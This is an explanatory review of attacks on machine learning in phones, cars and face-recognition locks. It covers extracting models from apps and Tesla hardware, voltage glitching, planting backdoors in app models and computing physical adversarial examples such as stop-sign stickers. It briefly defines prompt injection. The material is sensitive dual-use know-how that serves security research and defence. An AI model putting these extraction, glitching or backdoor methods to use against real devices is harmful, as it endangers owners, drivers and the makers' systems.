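# Security of machine learning in smart devices, autonomous vehicles and on-device face recognition

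## How machine learning works inside a device, and what an attack on it is

Machine learning is a way of making software in which an algorithm works out the rule for a task from examples, instead of a programmer writing it. The result is a model, which consists of a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations and the numbers set during training, called weights, of which there are often millions. Most such models are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic. Running a finished model on new data is called inference. For example, a traffic-sign model takes a photograph of a street and computes labels and positions for the signs in it, while the face recognition model in a phone takes a picture of a face and computes a list of numbers that the phone can compare with a stored list.

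Phones, door locks, cameras, voice assistants, robots and cars now run machine learning models on their own chips. Ordinary computer security applies to these devices, but an attacker who cannot break into the software may still be able to give the device an input that its model misreads. An input altered on purpose to cause such a misreading is called an *adversarial example*. Whether the misreading does any harm depends on the system around the model, which is easiest to see by following one input from end to end.

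### A face, from the camera to the unlocked phone

*Biometric security*, a page in Apple's security documentation, describes how Face ID unlocks a phone. A camera unit turns on when the user raises the phone or taps the screen. Once it detects a face, the phone checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device. The owner can switch off this attention check, except for unlocking with a mask on. The unit then projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face, uses them to build a depth map, and takes a flat infrared image.

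The next step, preprocessing, puts raw sensor data into the form the model expects. The phone assembles a sequence of images and depth maps and signs it digitally so that the receiving chip can tell genuine sensor data from injected data. The phone also randomizes the order of the captures and uses a device-specific dot pattern, which Apple describes as measures against digital and physical spoofs. A replayed recording should not match the newly chosen sequence.

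The signed data goes to the Secure Enclave, a *trusted execution environment*, which is a part of the chip that keeps its code and data separate from the normal operating system. A neural network there converts the data into a mathematical representation and compares it with the representations stored when the owner enrolled. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the company trained another network to resist photographs and masks. Showing a biometric sensor an artefact in place of a live person is called a *presentation attack*, and checking for a live person is called *liveness detection*. A mask therefore has to resemble the owner closely enough to pass the matching network and living skin closely enough to pass the other network.

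Face ID also updates its stored data. After a successful match, it may keep the new representation of the face for a limited number of further matches. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone takes another capture and adds it to the enrolled data, which lets Face ID adapt to changes such as a new beard. The result for a given face therefore depends partly on which faces the phone has recently accepted, and a tester who tries the same mask twice cannot assume that the stored data is the same both times. A match unlocks the phone or approves a payment; without one, the user can still enter the passcode. This description comes from the manufacturer, which gives no rate at which masks are accepted.

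### A road sign, from the camera to the dashboard or the brakes

Traffic sign recognition is common in cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence of it in the websites and manuals of at least 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Carmakers keep these systems closed, but *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) gives a detailed public account of one car's vision software. Tencent Keen Security Lab, the security team of a Chinese internet company, reverse-engineered the 2018 software of a Tesla Model S. The team studied how the car detects lane markings and rain, not signs, but the early stages of processing are much the same for any camera task.

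The camera delivered a raw image of 1280 by 960 pixels, with a wider brightness range than the network could accept. Preprocessing cut a few rows from the edges, compressed the brightness range and passed the result to the network. One large network with many outputs then handled most of the driving tasks. The model for signs is an object detector, a network that marks regions of the image and labels them. The lens, the sensor and the preprocessing all change an attacker's pattern on a sign before it reaches the detector, which is one reason an attack that works on an image file may fail on a road.

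As a car approaches a sign, its camera records the sign in many successive frames. Tracking links the detections from frame to frame, and a tracker typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after losing it. Wang and colleagues tested four production car models and found that they kept signs for longer. Once a car had detected a sign, it stored the sign's type and position until it had driven past, however long that took. A *hiding attack* makes a system miss an object that is there. Against a car that stores signs this way, it has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign. An *appearing attack*, which makes a system report an object that is not there, has to succeed only once.

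Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments. A hiding attack must succeed every time, so it works with probability *p*ⁿ. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so it works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten moments and *p* at 0.9, the hiding attack works about 35% of the time and the appearing attack practically always. Successive video frames are not independent, so this calculation shows only which attack is more likely to succeed.

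Sensor fusion is the stage at which the device combines several sources. One example is intelligent speed assistance, which tells drivers the speed limit and reacts when they exceed it. A recital in the European Union's rules for these systems (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) allows them to use cameras, map data and machine learning, but gives real numerical signs precedence over any other information in the car. This is sensible where roadworks have changed the limit, but it also means that a correct map is not supposed to override a forged sign if the camera system classifies the sign as real.

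The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) calls the output the "perceived speed limit", as distinct from the limit that legally applies. The car must display it at least when the driver exceeds it, and must either warn the driver or try to hold the speed down. The driver can switch the system off. Ordinarily, the car must determine the limit no later than 2.0 seconds after passing the sign. The Commission requires this only for signs in reasonable condition, and lists vandalism among the kinds of damage that can exclude a sign. The approval test may well never cover a speed sign with an attacker's stickers on it.

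Self-driving cars have further stages. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), follows errors from the sensors through perception, localization, tracking, prediction of other road users' movements, planning and control. A *LiDAR* sensor, for example, measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. An attacker can create a ghost vehicle by firing pulses timed to look like reflections. Feeding a sensor a false signal is called *sensor spoofing*. A ghost some distance ahead gives the car no immediate reason to brake hard. But if it moves and persists over many frames, the tracker starts following it, the prediction stage extends its path into the car's own, and the planner brakes. If the ghost lasts for only one frame, the tracker discards it. Sensor fusion may suppress even a lasting ghost when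 the camera shows an empty road.

An attack has *model-level success* when the model's output is wrong, and *system-level success* when the device as a whole does the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues insist that model-level success does not guarantee system-level success. Their analysis leaves out end-to-end driving systems, in which a network turns sensor data more or less directly into driving commands, and it is unclear how much of the stage-by-stage reasoning would hold there.

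### Why the model is in the device, and who can reach it

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, lists privacy, delay and network load as reasons to run a model on the device instead of sending every image to a data centre. It adds that regulation often restricts the transfer of medical and financial data. A device that runs its own model also works without a connection. Makers usually train the model on large computers, compress it to fit the device's memory and battery, and ship it.

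Shipping it gives every buyer a copy, and one of the buyers may be an attacker. In a phone app the copy is often a file in a recognisable format. Recovering a model's weights or structure from a device, or copying its behaviour, is *model extraction*. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI that runs on phones, sort attackers by the point at which they act:

- An input-level attacker controls what the model receives and leaves the model and the device alone. The means may be a mask held up to a lock or an *adversarial patch*, a printed or displayed pattern that makes a model misread the scene it is in. Against a language model it may be *prompt injection*, text or speech that the model obeys as if its user had given the instruction.
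- A model-level attacker reaches the stored model, and either copies it or changes its weights or structure. A changed model can go wrong on perfectly ordinary inputs.
- An execution-level attacker observes or disturbs the model while it runs, for instance by reading decrypted weights out of memory or by inferring the model's structure from the power that the chip draws.

Huang and colleagues consider control over the input a strong assumption, and less practical than access to the stored model, because a phone's owner normally decides what goes into it. That is reasonable for an app that checks its user's skin for melanoma, but not for a car, whose camera films whatever is beside the road, or for a stolen phone or a door lock, where the attacker is the person in front of the lens. An attacker can take apart the stored model on a phone he has bought, but changing the copy on someone else's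 phone is harder.

An attacker can also combine these roles by extracting the model from his own device, using it at leisure to compute a misleading input, and then presenting that input to someone else's device of the same type. Attacks that use misleading inputs, known as adversarial attacks, make up roughly a third of the attack literature that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, but they found no paper on defending on-device inference against such attacks. Half of the defence papers deal with model theft.

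Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows, which is separate from what he can access. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines a *white-box attack* as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a *black-box attack* as one made with little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. It calls everything in between gray-box. By this definition, an extracted model allows only a gray-box attack, since the training data stays with the maker. For devices, it is more useful to call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, because he computes the attack from its weights and structure. Possessing the device does not always provide this knowledge. Tencent Keen Security Lab had complete control of the Tesla's driving computer but still treated its rain-detection network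 as a black box, because Tesla had compiled some of the layers in a private format.

An attacker who doesn't have the target model can compute the adversarial example on a model they do have, called a *surrogate model*, and hope that it also works on the target. If it does, the attack is said to *transfer*. Wang and colleagues tested cars this way, using patterns computed on publicly available sign detectors.

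### Misleading a model and exploiting software

The Tesla research includes both kinds of attack on the same car. In the first, the lab computed a picture and displayed it on a television in front of the windscreen. The rain network wrongly detected water, and the wipers started on dry glass. All the car's software was running as written. While developing the picture, the lab used its access to the car's computer to read the network's score for each attempt, but the finished picture works without a break-in.

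The other attack was an ordinary software exploit, which uses a flaw in a program to make the device do something its maker never permitted. Through such flaws, the lab gained full control of the driving computer, injected code into the program that sends commands to the steering, and turned the wheels with a wireless gamepad. The attack did not require any error in a model's output. A *zero-day* is a flaw for which the maker has issued no fix.

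In hacker contests, teams try to break into products, or to defeat or defend models, under set rules and usually for prizes. At hacker conferences, researchers present and demonstrate such work, as Tencent Keen Security Lab did with its remote break-in to Autopilot at Black Hat USA in 2018.

Tesla responded differently to the two findings, in replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its research. It said that it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the steering attack with updates in 2017 and 2018. It said of the wiper finding that a television in front of a windscreen was not a situation drivers would face, "nor is it a safety or security issue". That is a reasonable view of the stakes for wipers, but the replies also reflect a technical difference. A software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code that the maker can correct. The misreading of a picture comes from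 the network's weights as a whole, and NIST observes that defences for widely used machine-learning algorithms appear to work in practice but lack the kind of security proof that parts of cryptography have. A maker can retrain the network to resist one picture without knowing whether it will resist another.

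## Getting hold of a device's model

A tester learns most about a model by having a copy of it. How hard a copy is to get depends on how the maker shipped the model. Anyone can unpack a plain model file from a phone app, but extracting a model from a recent Tesla's driving computer takes soldering and a lot of time. Some methods recover the complete weights and structure, others only the structure, and others only a record of the model's outputs.

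### Reading the file out of an app

An Android app is an archive, and its model is usually just a file inside. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how many developers leave that file readable. They downloaded 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, then searched each for libraries that run neural networks and for files that looked like models. They identified encrypted models by measuring how random the bytes were, because encrypted data is almost perfectly random and ordinary model files are not. Of the 1,468 apps that ran machine learning on the phone, 602 (41%) did not protect their models. On Google Play, 26% of the machine-learning apps used protected models, compared with 66% in the larger of the two Chinese stores.

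A readable model file reveals both the weights and the structure. A competitor can build the model into another product and avoid the licence fee, which for one company's face recognition software was $50,000 to $200,000 a year. Extraction is also a security problem because apps share models. Sun and colleagues found the same encrypted liveness detection model in 81 apps, so anyone who extracts it from the least protected app can prepare an attack on all the others.

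These apps date from about 2020, so the 41% figure may no longer hold, but some apps still contain readable models. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) unpacked 38,387 apps, tried to load every file that looked like a model, and obtained 89 models.

### Capturing the decrypted model from memory

Encryption protects the file in storage, but the phone has to decrypt the model before running it. Sun and colleagues exploited this with a second tool, which they ran on their own phones. The tool added code to a running app to copy large blocks of memory just before the app released them, when the model was fully loaded and decrypted.

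The team tried this on 82 apps. In most of them it could not reach the machine-learning function, often because a loan or banking app required a local phone number or bank account. It reached the function in 29 apps and recovered the model in 18 of those, which is 62%, although the paper prints 66%. This rate is not an estimate for protected apps in general, because the team picked the Chinese apps for popularity and variety. Because some apps share models, the 18 successes affected 347 apps. One lender had encrypted its models separately, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive as well, but this did not protect them because the app itself had to remove every layer.

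*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports less success with the same technique, which failed for nearly half of the encrypted models in the several apps tested. Some extracted models lacked the description of their inputs and outputs, which made them unusable. In other cases, an unfamiliar decryption routine left the expected memory block empty. The researchers could often reconstruct a missing description by tracing the app's calls to the model, but they had no general solution for unfamiliar decryption routines.

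Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) automated the work further with *DeMistify*, a tool that finds the code an app uses to load and call its model, then uses that code to run the model for someone else's purposes. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 apps (82.73%). This figure counts apps whose models the tool could reuse, so it does not update the extraction rate for encrypted models. Reuse lets an attacker get the model's output for any input, which is enough for many black-box attacks.

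### Turning the file into a model that can be attacked

An attacker who has a model's weights still needs gradients to carry out a white-box attack. Gradients measure how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly. TensorFlow Lite, Google's widely used format for phone models, can run a model but cannot compute gradients. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this limitation protects models from attack. They extracted 244 models from 173,905 Google Play apps and tried to convert them to PyTorch, a research framework that can compute gradients, through an open exchange format called ONNX. Existing tools converted only 16 of them.

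Many of the failures came from compression. To save memory, a phone model may store each weight as an 8-bit integer *x*, with a scale *s* and a zero point *z* shared by a group of weights, so that the real weight is *s*(*x* − *z*). The converters added this formula to the network as an extra operation that PyTorch could not handle. The team's tool, REOM, does the calculation once, stores the resulting weights and deletes the extra operation. It also rewrites operations that exist only on phones as combinations of ordinary ones. If it doesn't recognise an operation, it tries the standard operation with the most similar name and accepts it if the outputs nearly agree on 100 random inputs.

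REOM converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%). All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations for which it found no equivalent. On nine models with public test images, the converted copies came within 1.4 percentage points of the originals' accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report that attacks using the converted copies succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier attacks through surrogate models, with alterations a hundredth of the size. In these tests, the altered images were given to the models as files and were not captured by a camera.

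The best-known extraction of this kind involved Apple. In August 2021 the company announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known child abuse images. Since copies of a picture can differ in size and compression, the phone would compare short fingerprints, called hashes, instead of files. A neural network called NeuralHash would reduce each photo to a 96-bit hash, which was supposed to be the same for near-identical pictures. Within two weeks, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar reported that the network was already present in released versions of Apple's software, and published a way to convert it to the ONNX format. Within a day, someone produced a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash, from a picture of a dog and an image that looked like grey noise.

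Apple told the news site Motherboard that the extracted model was a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one for iCloud. Under the published design, Apple would learn of matches only after an account had about 30 of them, and a second hash on its servers and then a human reviewer would check them. A collision therefore fooled the model but not necessarily the whole system. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, so it remained unknown how often a collision could have got an innocent user reported. The episode still showed how soon after extraction a model can be attacked.

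### Decompiling a compiled model

Some makers ship no model file. Instead, they use a deep-learning compiler to turn the network into machine code for a particular chip, which embeds the weights and operations in an ordinary-looking program. Recovering the model means decompiling that program in three steps: identifying which mathematical operation each function performs, finding each operation's settings, and reassembling the network with its weights.

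*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses a language model for the first step, reading the decompiled code and naming the operation. It then runs the program on trivial inputs and monitors its memory to recover the connections and weights. An earlier decompiler used a classifier trained separately for each compiler version. Li and colleagues found that 57.9% of the classifier's training data for one compiler also appeared in its test data, and that the classifier performed poorly on other versions once they removed the overlap.

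NeuroDeX recovered nearly identical models from 88 programs with uncompressed weights. From eight programs with compressed weights, it recovered approximate copies whose top prediction was correct 72% of the time on average. Devices with little memory tend to run compressed models, so the second result is probably more relevant to phones and cameras. A copy with 72% accuracy would still make a useful surrogate. The test programs came from 12 common networks, and an unusual commercial design may be harder to recover. The attacker must also be able to run the program and observe its memory, which a locked-down device may prevent.

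### Listening to the chip, or only to the answers

If the attacker can't read the program or its memory, the hardware may still leak information through unintended signals, called side channels. For example, a chip's power consumption varies with the calculation, so a large layer leaves a different power trace from a small one. Huang and colleagues' survey describes how Liu and Wang recorded the power consumption of open-source models on a phone, trained a predictor on the recordings, and used it to infer an unknown model's architecture from its power trace. Another attack, DeepCache, uses a program on the same processor. The program fills the processor's fast memory (the cache), lets the model run, and then checks which of its own entries the model has displaced. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists electromagnetic emissions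 among the threats to edge devices.

The power attack recovers a model's structure without its weights, which is less than an extracted model file gives. But many developers adapt public models, and an attacker who recognises the original has a close surrogate for the adapted version. Huang and colleagues cite an attack of this type that fooled 38 of 53 apps with adapted models. However, that attack identified the public models from extracted files, and identifying them from a power trace would be more error-prone.

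An attacker can also copy the model's behaviour without examining the inside of the device. The attacker submits many inputs, records the answers, and trains a substitute model to give the same ones. Researchers call the closeness of the match "fidelity". Zhao and colleagues deal mainly with cloud services, which return an answer to every paying customer. Cao and colleagues, cited in the survey by Huang and colleagues, collected such pairs of inputs and answers on a phone by adding code to Android apps. A door lock provides much less information for training a substitute, since it only opens or stays shut.

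### Glitching Tesla's driving computer

Makers of expensive systems use more than file encryption. Tesla's Autopilot computer runs only software that Tesla has signed, and researchers from TU Berlin had to disturb the hardware to get in. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the abstract of their talk at the 37C3 hacker congress, reports that they gained root privileges (complete control of the operating system) and could extract any code and user data. They also obtained a key, unique to each computer, that identifies it to Tesla's servers. They did this partly because the protection that keeps competitors away from Tesla's models also keeps outsiders away from camera recordings that could help investigate a crash.

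*Glitching AP4*, a follow-up talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues about the 2023 generation of the computer, explains the attack in detail. When the computer starts, a program built into the chip loads a certificate from a separate memory chip and compares its hash with a stored value. If they match, the certificate authenticates the keys that sign the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on. An attacker can write his own certificate to the memory chip, but it should fail the comparison. A voltage glitch is a very brief drop in the chip's power supply. If it happens during the comparison, the processor makes an error and continues as though the certificate were Tesla's. It then accepts software that the attacker has signed.

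Most glitches do nothing or crash the system, so the attacker repeats them automatically. On the one chip the team measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. At 33 attempts per second, the attack succeeds roughly every six seconds. The attack was mostly the same as on the 2019 generation, and the team found no new countermeasures.

The attack requires access to the bare circuit board. The researchers removed components, disconnected part of the processor from its normal power supply and attached their own equipment. Nobody could do this unnoticed to a parked car, but an owner or a competitor with a second-hand computer has as much time as they need.

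Tesla also encrypts the neural network's weights, which are readable only in secure memory in the chip's neural-network processor. The key is more exposed, because another processor on the chip decrypts it and temporarily holds it in its own memory, where an attacker who controls that processor can read it. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key among the things they can extract and name Tesla's weights as the property most at risk, although their slides do not present a decrypted network. The chip's root key seems safe, because dedicated circuits use it without placing it in readable memory. The team recommends handling other keys the same way and expects such analysis to become harder for outsiders soon.

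### Putting a changed model back

Someone who can extract a model can also alter it, for example by adding a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behavior only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. The early DeepPayload attack, which Huang and colleagues describe in their survey, adds a small trigger detector and a branch that takes over the network's output. Anyone who compares the altered network's structure with the original can see these additions.

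Wei and colleagues avoided it by rebuilding a trainable copy of the extracted model and retraining it on images with hidden triggers. Another network generates a different, barely visible trigger for each image, so a defender can't search for one repeated pattern. On models from real apps, the attack succeeded 12.50% more often on average than DeepPayload and did less damage to normal performance. They describe a hypothetical security camera that labels a rifle as a mobile phone whenever the hidden trigger is in view.

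An attacker does not always have to retrain a model to plant a backdoor in it. An attack called TYPHON calculates new values for selected weights and writes them into the model. Another type of backdoor stays dormant until the developer compresses the model for the phone, so checking the full-precision version does not reveal it.

Getting the changed model onto someone else's device is the hard part. A repackaged app no longer has the developer's valid signature, so the attacker has to persuade the victim to install it from elsewhere or compromise the supplier. Backdoors therefore seem more dangerous when developers use ready-made models from third parties than when an attacker has only a copy of the finished app.

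### What the protections stop

Most of the cost figures in the table come from the survey by Huang and colleagues. They cover different models and devices, so they indicate the kind of cost but can't be used for ranking.

| Protection | Attack it is meant to stop | Reported cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | Copying the model from the app package | Managing keys; decryption on loading | The decrypted model appears in memory |
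| Obfuscation (ModelObfuscator) | Reading the structure and weights from the file | About 1% more delay, 20% more memory, and 3.2 to 59.8 MB more storage | Observing the model while it runs |
| Binding the model to one app (MMGuard) | Using it elsewhere, or altering it | 50 to 69% added to start-up time | An attacker can analyse and change the checking code |
| Whole model in a trusted execution environment (TZ-LLM) | Capture from memory, even by a compromised operating system | 5.2 to 28.3% longer wait for a language model's first output | Needs support from the chip and the software |
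| Disguised weights on a fast processor outside that environment (ArrowCloak) | Reading the weights from that processor | 46% more running time than without the disguise | An attack broke earlier disguises |
| Watermark (THEMIS) | None; it helps prove theft afterwards | Up to 12.76% lower accuracy | Converting the model or filtering its answers |

Obfuscation renames the parts of a model, hides its weights in code or adds meaningless layers. Its basic limit, as Huang and colleagues point out, is that the disguised model must still give the right answers, so it has to reassemble the real calculation somewhere while it runs. A later method, DynaMO, combines neighbouring operations so that neither makes sense by itself. With DynaMO, an attacker could extract 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76%, but memory use rose by 28.1%.

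A trusted execution environment runs calculations where the attacker can't watch them. These environments are slow because they have little memory and, traditionally, no easy access to the graphics processor, which 54% of the machine-learning apps in Sun and colleagues' collection used. Designers therefore often keep only the sensitive part inside and send the heavy arithmetic outside with disguised weights. An attack called ArrowMatch defeated several such disguises for language models. Developers usually adapt a public model, and the private weights, treated as vectors, still point in much the same direction as the public ones. By comparing directions, the attacker can match the disguised weights to their public counterparts and undo the disguise. ArrowCloak, a defence by the same researchers, randomises the directions first.

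Newer systems such as ASGARD and TZ-LLM bring the fast processor into the protected area, so speed may no longer be the main obstacle, but adoption is still a problem. In 2020, Sun and colleagues told 12 companies that their models were leaking. Five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect the models. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues still find no widely adopted system that lets ordinary developers run a model in a trusted execution environment without extra work.

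Watermarking can help an owner show that a model was stolen. The owner gives the model a secret reaction to certain inputs, and if a competitor's app reacts the same way, that is evidence of copying. Technically, the watermark is a backdoor used for a legitimate purpose. In *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues designed a tool that an app store could use to add watermarks to finished apps without the developer's training data, and it worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. A watermark would help a company in a dispute with a competitor, but it does nothing against an attacker who keeps the stolen model private and uses it to find inputs that cause errors in the original.

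## Computing an input that a model misreads

An attacker with a working copy of a model can compute an adversarial example. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of error that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss.

### The largest error within a limit

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a maximisation. If *x* is the image, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves:

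maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

The limit *ε* keeps the altered image close enough to the original that a person would still label it correctly. Without it the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with one of a speed limit sign. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label and minimises the loss for that label instead.

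A deep network is too complicated for an exact solution, so attackers approximate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treat the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels near *x*. The gradient then shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, and the best change moves every pixel by the full *ε* in that direction:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

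This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one backward pass through the network. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and *ε* at 0.25, it made one network misread 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read these digits easily, since the originals are almost purely black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues also show a photograph that a network mislabeled after a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

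Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeat the calculation in small steps of size *α*, with a new gradient each time:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

If a pixel falls outside the permitted range, the clip operation sets it to the nearest value within that range. The team compared the methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The one-step method halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest values of *ε*, but raising *ε* barely helped until it reached 32 on a scale of 255, when the noise was starting to obscure the picture for people too. An iterated version, aimed at the label that the network rated least likely, made the network misread most images at a fairly small *ε*.

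Mądry and colleagues call the same iteration projected gradient descent, and start it from random points within the limit. They ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several test images. The runs ended at quite different altered images, but with almost the same loss. They conclude that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better, but acknowledge that isolated inputs with far higher loss could exist where gradient methods do not find them. Running the attack from several starting points therefore gives a tester a good estimate of the worst case, but does not prove that no worse input exists.

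### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest model to attack is a linear one, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each pixel by 0.01 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 if its weight is negative. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and all 10,000 together add 1.0.

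If the attacker chooses the directions at random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01. The deliberate change shifts the score by 1, a hundred times as much, although every pixel moves by the same amount in both cases. If an image scores 0.6 and the model changes its answer when the score falls below zero, the deliberate change can easily change the answer, while random noise practically never will.

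For *n* weights of average size *m*, the worst change shifts the score by *εmn*. This shift grows with *n* while the change to each pixel stays the same, so an attacker can move the score further on a large image than on a small one. The calculation also explains why a maker learns almost nothing about adversarial examples from testing with random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues also use it to explain transfer. They argue that networks trained for the same task behave like similar linear models, so a change that lines up with the weights of one should roughly line up with those of another.

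The linear explanation fits deep networks less well. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible images into a huge number of regions and are exactly linear only within each one. If the linear explanation were complete, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions, and that moving in the gradient-sign direction crosses more boundaries than moving in a random one. The success of the iterated attack also suggests that the linear explanation is incomplete, because the gradient of a linear score never changes direction, so recomputing it would gain nothing. The linear example shows why many small, coordinated changes have more effect than noise, but not why a given deep network fails on a given image. Ji, Hu and colleagues write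 in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) that there is still no widely accepted explanation.

### From an image file to a sheet of paper

These methods assume that the attacker can set every pixel. To attack a device through its camera, he has to put the pattern on a real surface. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light. After software cropped the pictures, the network still misread a large fraction of them.

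To measure the loss, the team defined a destruction rate. Among images that the network misread only after they were altered, this is the share that it reads correctly again once they are printed and photographed. According to a survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), one-step examples held up well when photographed, but iterated ones did not. The iterated attack is stronger on digital files, but it depends on finer detail, which printing and photographing blur.

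*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with limits of 2 to 16 out of 255 and found that printing destroyed the ordinary changes from both methods, so the network classified the photographs correctly. The remedy was to calculate the loss on the picture as it looks after printing and photographing, then apply the gradient as though those stages had left the picture unchanged. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, cut the network's accuracy to zero in many of the settings. The resulting images worked poorly as files because they were made for printing. It is unclear why so many unadapted examples survived in 2016 but not in 2024, though the printers may be the reason.

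### Whether a moving camera removes the threat

Kurakin's team held the phone roughly square to the page. A car's camera sees a sign from a changing distance and angle, and in July 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this removes most of the danger. They printed altered stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres the detector found signs with an iterated pattern only 45% as often as unaltered ones, but at 1.5 metres it found them 96% as often. They also fixed larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to a stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run the detector labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames, and it rarely made any other mistake. A car that took a majority vote over its recent frames would ignore such errors.

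The distance experiment was weaker than those percentages suggest, because at 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs, leaving few detections for an attack to prevent. One coarse pattern, computed on a sign classifier, even worked better from further away. The more serious limitation was that each pattern had been computed for a single view. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could build a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions.

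OpenAI answered within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a network labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. When he computed the change over many random sizes and rotations at once, the network kept the wrong label through all of them.

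Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call the method expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution *T* of transformations *t* that the camera may apply, such as changes in distance, angle and lighting, and solves:

maximise the average over *t* of log *P*(*y*\* | *t*(*x*′)), subject to the average over *t* of *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) < *ε*

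Here *P* is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's chosen label *y*\*, and *d* measures how different the altered and original objects look after the transformation. At every step, the attacker draws a batch of random transformations, calculates the gradient through each one, and adjusts the pattern using the average gradient. A pattern that fools the model from only one position scores badly on average, so the search moves away from it.

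Altered versions of 1,000 photographs got the chosen label in 96.4% of random views. For three-dimensional objects, the transformation includes the computer graphics that turn a surface pattern into a picture of the object. Simulated objects got the chosen label in 83.4% of views. The team then printed two objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each. The network labelled a toy turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled a baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten.

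Making the input robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change. The attacker must also guess the range well, because the input may fail under conditions that the calculation left out.

### RP2 and the stop sign

The best-known attack on a road sign uses the same idea. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted black and white stickers that would make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, while people took them for graffiti. Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, looks for the change *δ* that solves:

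minimise *λ*‖*M* · *δ*‖ + NPS + the average over *i* of *L*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M* · *δ*), *y*\*)

The last term is the loss for the attacker's chosen label, averaged over many pictures *xᵢ* of the sign. The function *Tᵢ* matches the pattern's position and tilt to those of the sign in each picture. Athalye and colleagues used only simulated views, but RP2 also uses real photographs from different distances and angles, because simulation can miss physical effects.

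*λ* sets how heavily the size of the change counts, and *M* is a mask, a grid with ones where the stickers go and zeros elsewhere. The mask keeps the change off the background, which the attacker cannot control, and confines it to shapes that resemble graffiti. To choose where the stickers go, the team first let the whole sign change, with a penalty that favoured altering few pixels. The changes were concentrated where the network was most sensitive, so the team put the mask there and ran the calculation again.

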